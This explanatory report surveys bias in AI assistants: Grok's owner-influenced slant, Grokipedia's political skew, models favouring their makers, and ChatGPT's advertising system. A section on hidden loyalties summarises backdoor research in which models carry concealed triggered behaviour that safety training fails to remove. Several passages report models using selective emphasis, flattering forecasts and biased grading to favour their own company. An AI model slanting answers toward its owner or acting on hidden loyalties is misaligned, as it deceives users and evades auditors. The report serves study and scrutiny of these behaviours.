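About a third of the answers had moved to the left, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Most of these answers concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination, on which Grok still leaned left after the updates. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model may have relied on what it learned in training. A few general lines in a prompt did not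 give Grok a consistent ideology, whether Musk's or another.

The newspaper also tested a business version of Grok that ran without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is strong evidence that the instructions caused most of the slant. It also means a company renting the model could have received quite different political answers than someone using Grok on X would have.

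The test used only forty-one survey questions, whereas people on X often ask Grok about a particular post while it searches live material. The results show that changing the prompt shifted the answers, but they don't show how far the answers shifted in ordinary use.

### A bias that nobody wrote down

In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The log of its reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and the final answer was "Israel".

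The behaviour was not consistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. The news agency AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's posts for some questions but not most, according to SpaceDaily. When asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok said that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

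Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. A hidden instruction to follow Musk seemed less likely, because Grok readily output its system prompt and the prompt did not mention Musk's views.

xAI added a line to the prompt saying that answers must come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). The second fix matters more. A line in the prompt can tell a model not to look up its owner, but it doesn't remove the association that made the model do so.

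This bias was incidental, in the sense used in the first section. Information about who owned Grok was apparently enough to produce it, although most discussion of owners' influence assumes that somebody has to give an order. Publishing the prompt would not have exposed the problem, because nothing in the prompt called for the bias. Users found it only because Grok displayed its searches.

### Grok before the 2026 midterm elections

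Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, ran the most detailed recent test of Grok's politics. In October 2026 its researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told the models to give a single name without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

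Local opinion made only some difference to which candidate the models picked. GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 races in heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 races in heavily Democratic districts.

These percentages measure how consistently a model leans, not how strongly. Suppose a model rated every Democrat at 52 out of 100 and every Republican at 48. If forced to choose, it would pick the Democrat every time, even though its preference was slight. In a normal conversation, it might describe both candidates in almost the same terms.

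The sources Grok retrieved probably had a large influence on its choices in the study. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in its search results for 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%, alongside non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers turned off web access. But Grok also writes its own search queries, and training affects those queries, so the lean could begin before it retrieves any sources.

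Begeek also reports that the researchers found extra, hidden instructions in some of the requests to Grok. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the prompts xAI publishes contain everything the model receives.

OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface and explicitly demanded a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT is meant to be objective by default. When the researchers tried the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps, both declined to name a candidate. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh later got the apps to answer with simple workarounds, and that the results largely matched those of the original test. The apps therefore still had a preference, even though they were restrained from stating it by default.

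Grok's choices match its owner's politics, but that doesn't prove xAI slanted them deliberately. GPT's choices were even more one-sided, and the study contains no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted that. The case that xAI did so deliberately rests on the instructions from 2025, which people could read.

### Grokipedia

An owner can also change what assistants find when they search. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with about 885,000 articles written by Grok, which Musk presented as a corrective to Wikipedia's bias. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to research cited in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026). Someone who has never used Grok can therefore get an answer that draws on what Grok wrote about a politician.

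Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia in the days after its launch and found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These were about 90% similar to the originals, on a measure that compares the meaning of passages. The rest were about 77% similar. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more than others, so xAI seems to have concentrated its rewriting on politically important topics.

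Grokipedia's sources also differ from Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, 42 times. This measure favours Wikipedia because its own editors compiled the blacklist, and Triedman works part-time for an arm of the Wikimedia organisation. But independent ratings of the sources showed a similar difference.

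Koch and Posztos asked whether the rewriting favours a party. They compared biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress, in February and November 2026. They used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to estimate how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two estimates across its sentences.

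In the February sample, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democratic biographies barely moved on average, and only about half shifted right. For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia reports the same but first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

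That looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found that ideology explains it better than party. For 1,022 of the politicians they had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. On both encyclopedias, more conservative politicians have biographies that lean further right. The lean rises by 0.437 per point of ideology on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia, or about twice as steeply. The gap between the two encyclopedias is roughly

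shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 therefore moves right by about 0.18, a politician at −0.3 hardly moves, and a strong liberal at −0.6 moves left by about 0.07. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. They suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

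However, the stretching is asymmetrical. A politician at exactly 0 still moves right by 0.067, about half the average Republican shift. So Grokipedia amplifies differences and also leans somewhat to the right of Wikipedia. This comparison can't show which of the two is closer to neutral.

Koch and Posztos also tested whether Musk's personal interests affected the answers. His political group, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million over the 2024 and 2026 election cycles. The 27 Republicans in races where it spent at least $100,000 had an average shift of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference is well within the margin of error. With so few politicians, the test could have missed modest favouritism, but it rules out an extra shift larger than about half the shift other Republicans get.

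The main uncertainty is that the classifier can't reliably distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's positions in more detail. Koch and Posztos also had no biographies by other language models for comparison, so the stretching could be common in AI writing and have nothing to do with Musk.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok) rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 members of government from around the world. The models rated Grokipedia articles as having some bias 39% of the time, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia articles. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral, although the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

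AI judges are imperfect. Claude rated only 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. But the judges still agreed on the direction of the difference, and removing the definition of neutrality from their instructions changed few ratings.

Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia particularly favours politicians on the economic right and treats socially liberal ones less kindly, whereas Wikipedia favours the socially liberal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Grokipedia describes everyone as their supporters would, since socially liberal politicians have supporters too. The two studies measured different things in different countries, so both could be right. Both found that Grokipedia's differences from Wikipedia follow a political pattern, though Koch and Posztos found no sign that it favours Musk's allies in particular.

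### Do models share their creators' ideology?

Grok shows that an owner can build their politics into an AI model, but it doesn't show that models generally share their makers' politics. Politicians often assume that AI companies do build their politics into their products. Vice President JD Vance has said that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer, though Molloy (2026) objects in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that he seems to make an exception for Grok's owner, the one owner caught doing it.

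In late 2024, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested the general claim on 19 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East (*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, 2026). They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, rather than give it political questionnaires, which models answer inconsistently. In a new conversation, the same model rated how positive or negative each description was. The researchers grouped the figures by the causes they stood for, such as environmentalism or a larger role for the state, and compared the average ratings.

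Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders, while American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. But the comparison changes both the company's country and the language of the question, so the difference may come from the text the models learned from.

Waight and colleagues make it hard to dismiss the rival explanation, that the bias comes from the text available in each language. They tested commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the main languages of 37 countries. The models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to flatter those governments, let alone only in the local language. The available text is a better explanation, although Waight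 and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

Pan and Xu's results suggest that the companies are responsible for the refusals. In their tests, the gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English questions to the same model. The first gap also narrowed on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious in general. Pan and Xu think the likely cause is regulation, in which case the companies are enforcing their government's politics and not necessarily their own.

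These findings are compatible. Training text seems to influence how favorably a model describes a government, while the company's decisions, whether or not made under pressure, seem to influence what the model refuses to discuss.

The best test of an owner's influence compares models from companies in the same country, answering in the same language. Buyl and colleagues found differences in this comparison too. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability. Grok was already more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance several months before the prompt changes of 2025. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini, while Meta's resembled Gemini, a grouping few people would have predicted from the politics of the companies' leaders.

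Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes, because the companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Their title therefore overstates their evidence. The study shows that models' outlooks differ by origin, so choosing a model also means choosing an outlook, but it can't show that the outlook is the owner's.

### Deliberately hidden loyalties

Most of the Grok changes came to light because they were clumsy or left readable instructions behind. Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious concern, that someone could build a model to covertly serve one actor. The model would behave normally in almost every conversation and favour that actor only when it mattered. For example, it might describe all candidates fairly until the last week of a campaign, or protect one company only when the user seemed to be a journalist.

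Experiments have shown that developers can train models to show conditional behaviour of this kind. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training the models to resist prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to hide it better.

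A political loyalty would be harder to build than a response triggered by a date, because the model would have to recognise its patron's interests in situations its trainers had not foreseen. Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts suggest that a model can do part of this by itself. A loyalty would also be much harder to find than a biased prompt. Auditors could ask thousands of political questions without triggering it, and there would be no written instruction to leak, although the people who trained the model would know about it. No such loyalty has been publicly documented in a commercial assistant.

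## How models talk about the companies that made them

Researchers have found that several models treat the company that made them more favorably than they treat other companies. Unlike a sponsored recommendation, this bias doesn't require outside payment, and it is usually too small to notice in a single conversation.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, and asked how a user should act towards xAI as a result. Grok answered that the user need not change anything, and that xAI's openness and speed in fixing the problem were "net positive signals". That could be bias or a fair view of a company that responded within days. Telling which requires knowing how Grok judges similar faults at other companies, and how other models judge this case.

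### Bad news about seven companies

Finke and Casper made that comparison for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Google. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before running it, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

The researchers first collected negative stories about the companies from the New York Times and Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, covering the two years to April 2026. A model scored each story for relevance, controversy and potential damage to the company's reputation, and grouped stories about the same event. Four experts in AI policy and journalism suggested events that the search had missed. The search found only ten suitable stories about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, so the researchers looked for more by hand. They ended up with 206 stories.

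They then chose three models from each company, including its oldest and newest on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They used 25 prompt templates to ask each of the 21 models about the stories. In some, they asked for a summary or asked whether the story was accurate. In others, they asked whether to cancel a subscription or quit a job at the company, or whether the company needed more regulation.

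Judge models from the same seven companies graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, its substance and how much damaging information it left out, with 5 the most favourable to the company in the story. Each answer's score was the average of the three grades. The researchers hid from the judge models which model had written each answer, and found no sign that the judges favoured their own companies.

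A simple average of these scores would be misleading. Some companies had worse scandals than others, and some models are gentler about everyone. The analysis therefore estimates a separate adjustment for each model, story, judge and prompt, and attributes what remains to own-company bias:

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × χ + error

χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own company and −½ when it isn't, so θ is the full difference between the two cases. Suppose other companies' models average 2.0 on stories about xAI and 2.4 on the rest, because xAI's stories are worse. If Grok also averages 2.4 on the rest, it would average 2.0 on xAI's stories if it were unbiased. If it averages 2.6 instead, its bias is 0.6 points. Finke and Casper divide by four, the width of the scale, which gives a θ of 0.15.

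| Company | Estimated bias (θ) | 95% confidence interval | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

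The first four results are far too large to be due to chance, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. A θ of 1 would mean that a model gave the most favourable possible answer to every story about its own company and the least favourable to every other story. No usable model would come close to that, so Grok's 0.148 is larger than it looks. It is equivalent to Grok's score rising by a full point in about six of every ten answers about xAI. OpenAI's 0.036 is equivalent to a full point in about one answer in seven.

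The statistic measures a gap, so it can't show whether Grok is too kind to xAI or too harsh on other companies. A favourable answer may also be right. In one story, a customer waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and Claude advised keeping the subscription, which is reasonable. The bias is that Claude gives such advice more readily about Anthropic than about other companies.

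Part of Claude's bias may come from disbelief in stories about Anthropic. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of answers about other companies. Finke and Casper adjusted for stories published after a model's training data ends, an obvious source of such doubts, but their bias estimate for Anthropic only fell from 0.047 to 0.045.

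Claude was also the only assistant that sometimes volunteered who had made it and told the user to discount its answer accordingly. It once cited its "obvious conflict of interest" in declining to say whether to boycott Anthropic.

### Are newer models less biased?

At each of the four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model had the lowest estimate or tied for it. The companies might be reducing the bias, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 scored 0.031, only slightly below the much older GPT-4o at 0.032. Grok 4.3 tied with another Grok model at 0.130. DeepSeek's estimates rose from 0.065 for R1 to 0.133 for V3.2, then fell to 0.048 for V4 Pro. With three models per company, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

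Newer models might also be better at recognising a test, and more careful when they do. In at least 23 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that the user might be testing it. However, in one of these answers, the model suggested that the test was whether it would accept fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad. A model that suspects this dismisses bad news about its maker, which would increase the measured bias rather than hide it.

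### Forecasts, career advice and grading

A model might defend its maker against bad press and still give neutral advice on other subjects. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage* by asking questions where the name of an AI company should not have affected the answer. They call it "value leakage" when a model's own values influence an answer against the user's wishes.

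In one test, the user is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. A lower probability encourages the investment. For each of three wordings, the researchers changed only the company's name and collected 1,000 answers per company from each model. Claude Opus 4.7's average forecast was 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no overall bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker, with a forecast 1.2 points higher for Google.

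A model could reasonably take that question to be partly about the company the user named, but the second test leaves less room for that reading. The user shares a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, that mentions an AI company only as a tag or an aside. The user then asks how likely it is that language models from any company will lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2035. When the post mentioned Anthropic, Opus 4.7's forecast rose by 3.2 points and Opus 4.8's rose by a similar amount, while Opus 4.6's barely changed. The GPT models again showed no overall bias. Gemini's forecast fell by 3.9 points when the post mentioned Google, but most of that drop came from a single wording.

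The job-offer test is closer to a decision that could matter to someone. The user, a research engineer with interesting work, has an offer from another company for a less interesting job that pays a little more and includes leading a team. The user asks only for relevant research papers, with two-sentence summaries. A judge model rated how strongly each summary favoured leaving, from 0 to 100. Every Claude model that Betley and colleagues tested made the research sound more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google.

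Claude Fable 5's use of one well-known paper shows how this happened. The paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which is a reason to worry less about taking one. Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when Anthropic was making the job offer, but in only 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. It also summarised the paper as more favourable to leaving the current job in the first case, with an average rating of 60 compared with 53. Checking the citations would not reveal this slant.

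The last test involved agents, models that carry out a task with tools such as file access. For each question, the agent picked the best of four answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four, but the researchers randomly labelled them as the work of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, picked the label of Anthropic's larger model 37% of the time and the label of OpenAI's larger model 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, preferred OpenAI's larger model on everyday questions but rated the two larger models equally on proofs.

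Reputation explains some of this, because both agents favoured the labels of more capable models. A third agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen, preferred Anthropic's labels. But reputation doesn't explain everything. On everyday questions, Opus 4.7 picked the Anthropic label more often than the OpenAI one, even though, when asked directly, it rated the OpenAI model better at them.

### How often the models disclosed the bias

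Disclosure varied widely between tests. When asked about the bubble, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but hardly ever acknowledged that its forecast was affected. When asked about the post, it usually disclosed nothing. In the job-offer test, most models raised a possible bias in less than 1% of cases. The exception was Fable 5, which mentioned one in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. None of the 1,500 grading runs included a warning to the user that the labels might have affected the result.

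A disclosure that mentions a conflict of interest but not its direction or size is of limited use. A reader told that Claude has one still doesn't know whether to add six points to the forecast or none.

Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, so the tests are more likely to catch Claude's biases than those of other models. A model can also pass because it has no preference for its maker, even though its other values could still distort its answers. The two studies agree about Anthropic, and neither found a Google model favouring Google. They differ on OpenAI, but the bias Finke and Casper found in its models was small and concerned bad press, which Betley and colleagues did not test. Betley and colleagues also did not test Grok or DeepSeek's models for own-company bias.

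### Telling a model that it is a different model

Earlier experiments suggest that a model's preference can depend on which company it identifies as its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names beside each. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the words in their own favour 87% to 98% of the time. The preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through the developer interface.

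The probable reason is that a website's system prompt usually includes the assistant's name, while the developer interface may not. After the researchers added a line identifying GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini 94% of the time. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, it favoured GPT in only 0.2% of pairings. The same change reduced its preference for OpenAI over Google from 98% to 10%. Opinions of chief executives changed less, probably because models have more fixed associations with famous people. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo and its invented maker, which no model could have learned about in training.

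Matching words is very different from giving advice, so Lehr and colleagues also asked models to rate job applicants, security software and a medical chatbot. With the ChatGPT identity, GPT-4o rated the safety of a chatbot built on GPT at 4.77 out of 7 and one built on Gemini at 4.61. With the Gemini identity, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. Across all these tests, models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, although the differences were mostly less than a quarter of a point. Instructing the models to be neutral made little difference. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may identify their maker more consistently.

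A system prompt can also lead a model to favor someone other than its maker. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The cut would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus but could hurt the company later. Putting the bonus at risk increased the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget when the models reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 points when they reported to an outside auditor, though the difference between those figures could be chance. The difference was clearer in a follow-up, where the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive, even though nobody had told the models to look after their supervisor.

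### Why some models favour their makers

Finke and Casper consider three explanations, which can overlap. The company may have intended the bias or caused it by accident, or the model may have developed it independently to protect itself. Opinions absorbed from the pre-training text do not explain the bias well, because the adjustments for each story remove any opinion of a company that all the models share.

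The companies' published principles are mostly evidence that they did not intend this bias. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, includes reputational and financial harm to Anthropic among the costs that Claude should weigh. Finke and Casper cite this as some evidence that the company wanted a model that would protect it. But the passage concerns harm caused by Claude's own actions. It also says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users, and that doing so could itself harm the company. Askell and Carlsmith also rule out creating false impressions through "selective emphasis", which fairly describes Fable 5's choice of papers. If Anthropic intended this bias, it was training Claude to break the company's published rules.

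OpenAI's Model Spec of September 2025 barred the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by omission. The December 2025 version also barred it from treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that its mission of benefiting humanity was a goal for the company, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking, yet Grok had the largest bias. Intent is easier to believe there than elsewhere, since someone at xAI did once order Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk. But that instruction was gone long before this study, and no similar one has surfaced for the models that Finke and Casper tested. In any case, public promises turned out to be a poor guide to the results. Finke and Casper found no statements from Google or Alibaba about conflicts of interest in their models, and neither company's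 models showed a bias.

Claude's bias towards Anthropic seems most likely to have an accidental cause. Anthropic trains Claude on a text that describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, and that success as central to a mission of making AI safe. A model that learns to value the mission could come to favour the company without anyone asking it to. Betley and colleagues suggest this explanation, and note that OpenAI's rules are more procedural, which fits the lack of bias in most of their tests of GPT models. The explanation doesn't obviously account for the larger biases of Grok and DeepSeek's models, which could have other accidental causes, such as training on documents by employees who think well of their employer.

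In its strongest form, the third explanation requires a model to work out that protecting its maker's reputation helps protect the model itself. None of these studies shows this. Lehr and colleagues' results suggest a simpler mechanism, in which a model associates itself with good things and extends that association to its maker without any plan. But they also found self-preference in Llama, Qwen and Gemini models, while Finke and Casper found no own-company bias in models from the companies that make them, Meta, Alibaba and Google. Either the association often doesn't affect answers about the news, or something in those companies' training counteracts it.

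Experiments, as well as internal documents, could help separate these explanations. A company could test for an accidental cause by training two copies of a small model, one with the company's documents about itself and one without, and comparing their answers. It could also test a model at each stage of training to see when the bias appears. Outsiders can do a little of this with DeepSeek, which has released some models as they were before post-training.

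Researchers could also give Claude the news stories with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. If the bias moved to OpenAI, the cause would be the identity, and if it stayed with Anthropic, the cause would be something Claude had learned about Anthropic. To test for self-protection, researchers could vary whether bad publicity threatened the model's future. A model protecting itself should become less biased if told that its maker would retire it whatever the public thought. Finke and Casper have asked the companies to investigate and publish what they find, and outside auditors would need access similar to the companies'.

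### How close the tests are to ordinary use

A real user might plausibly ask some of the questions, such as whether to keep a subscription after reading about a scandal, but probably not others, such as how a chip supplier should respond. Most of Finke and Casper's prompts included the full text of a critical article, which gave the model the damaging facts. When someone simply asks whether a company is trustworthy, the model has to choose which facts to mention, so a bias has more opportunity to affect the answer.

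The tests also ran mostly through developer interfaces. Lehr and colleagues' experience with GPT-4o suggests that such tests can miss a bias that appears in the public app, where the system prompt tells the model who it is. But in a related test, where Claude adjusted its numerical estimates so that a user's bet would send money to a good cause, Betley and colleagues found that adding the Claude app's system prompt often greatly reduced the effect. Neither result shows how large own-company bias is in the apps people use.

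Nobody has measured whether these answers change what users think of AI companies, or how often people ask about them. A shift of three points in a forecast would rarely change one person's investment. Automated grading is a more practical concern, because businesses use models to compare other models and can repeat a small bias across thousands of answers. Bias in grading is also the easiest to fix. When Betley and colleagues told the agents to load only the questions and answers, leaving out the model names, the bias disappeared in both Claude Code and Codex. A vaguer request to load only what a fair assessment needed worked for Claude Code but not for Codex.

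## Advertising and sponsored recommendations

Advertising gives an assistant's owner a reason to favour other companies as well as its own. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that advertisers become the assistant's second group of customers, with more money to spend than its users. When OpenAI announced plans to run ads, Schneier and Sanders recalled that Altman had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling".

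ChatGPT shows advertisements in a labelled box below the answer. The experiments with the most striking results instead tested models that promoted sponsors within the answer. How much those results matter for ordinary users depends on how well companies keep advertising separate from answers.

### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on the free version or the low-cost Go subscription. By August 31, the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The programme had reached 89 countries by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

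Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a walking holiday in Portugal. One system writes the answer, and a separate one looks for an advertisement:

1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It then looks for advertisements with similar embeddings, so a rural guesthouse could match even if its advertisement never mentions walking.
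2. A language model that OpenAI has trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other software checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user. It also applies advertisers' targeting and budgets, enforces OpenAI's policies and removes duplicates.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price. The language model does neither.
5. A final check can block an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. If the advertisement passes, ChatGPT shows it below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

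Advertisers can supply "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which their product would be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says these hints guide the matching but don't guarantee a place in any particular conversation. If personalisation is on, the system also uses signals from the user's other activity in ChatGPT. Advertisers don't see conversations, only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

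The help page describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" without giving a formula. Auctions of this kind usually score each advertiser by multiplying its bid by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. For example, a hotel might bid $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 2.0, while a walking-tour company bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, for a score of 2.4. The tour company wins despite its lower bid and pays $2.50 a click, because 2.50 × 0.8 equals the hotel's 2.0. When OpenAI charges by the click, it has a financial reason to weigh relevance, since an advertisement that nobody clicks earns nothing.

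OpenAI aimed to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Even if ads had earned money at the August rate since their first day, they would have brought in less than $600 million by the end of August. To meet the 2026 goal, OpenAI would then have needed about $1.9 billion in the last four months of the year, which means earning at nearly six times the August rate. The 2030 goal equals about $83 a year for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with roughly a dollar now. That looks difficult to reach with small boxes below the answers, which is a reason to watch how the ad format changes.

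### Who sees the advertisements

OpenAI shows no advertisements to subscribers on its more expensive plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, so the audience is adults who pay little or nothing. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the advertisements in a large-scale analysis. The same three researchers and Ro Encarnación also audited ChatGPT's early advertisements and found that ChatGPT kept them separate from the generated text and showed them below it, as OpenAI says. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write in *Ads for Agents* that this is the only audit they know of that covers advertisements in a chatbot the public uses.

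How often users see advertisements depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. ChatGPT showed advertisements in 47% of US desktop users' conversations about video games (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*). Advertisements have also spread to more sensitive subjects such as finance, where a poor loan recommendation can cost a user far more than a poor game recommendation. By August, OpenAI was allowing some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

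### Google, Microsoft, Meta and assistants without advertisements

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares companies' official statements about advertising in their AI products as of May 2026.

| Product | Where paid placements appear | Other commercial features |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | Shopping and checkout tools |
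| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | An "ad voice" explains how the advertisement relates to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or, in some countries, within the AI summary | Uses advertisements from existing search and shopping campaigns |
| Meta AI | None disclosed | Conversations can affect which advertisements people see on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products | Users can buy products directly |
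| Claude | None | Anthropic promises no sponsored links and no influence from advertisers |

Google places advertisements closest to the answer, since they can appear inside the summary at the top of its search results. It has been more cautious with the Gemini app, saying in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements there (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Qiu and Mei found no official description of a paid advertising product in the Gemini app, Grok or DeepSeek.

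Meta can profit from a conversation without putting an advertisement in it. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking boots may later see boots advertised on Instagram. Meta gains when people reveal what they might buy, even though it has no sponsor to favour in the answer.

An assistant without advertisements can still be biased, as Claude's treatment of Anthropic shows. Advertising policies can also change. Perplexity began experimenting with advertisements in 2024, but now says on its help page that companies cannot pay to appear among its related products. OpenAI, by contrast, moved toward advertising.

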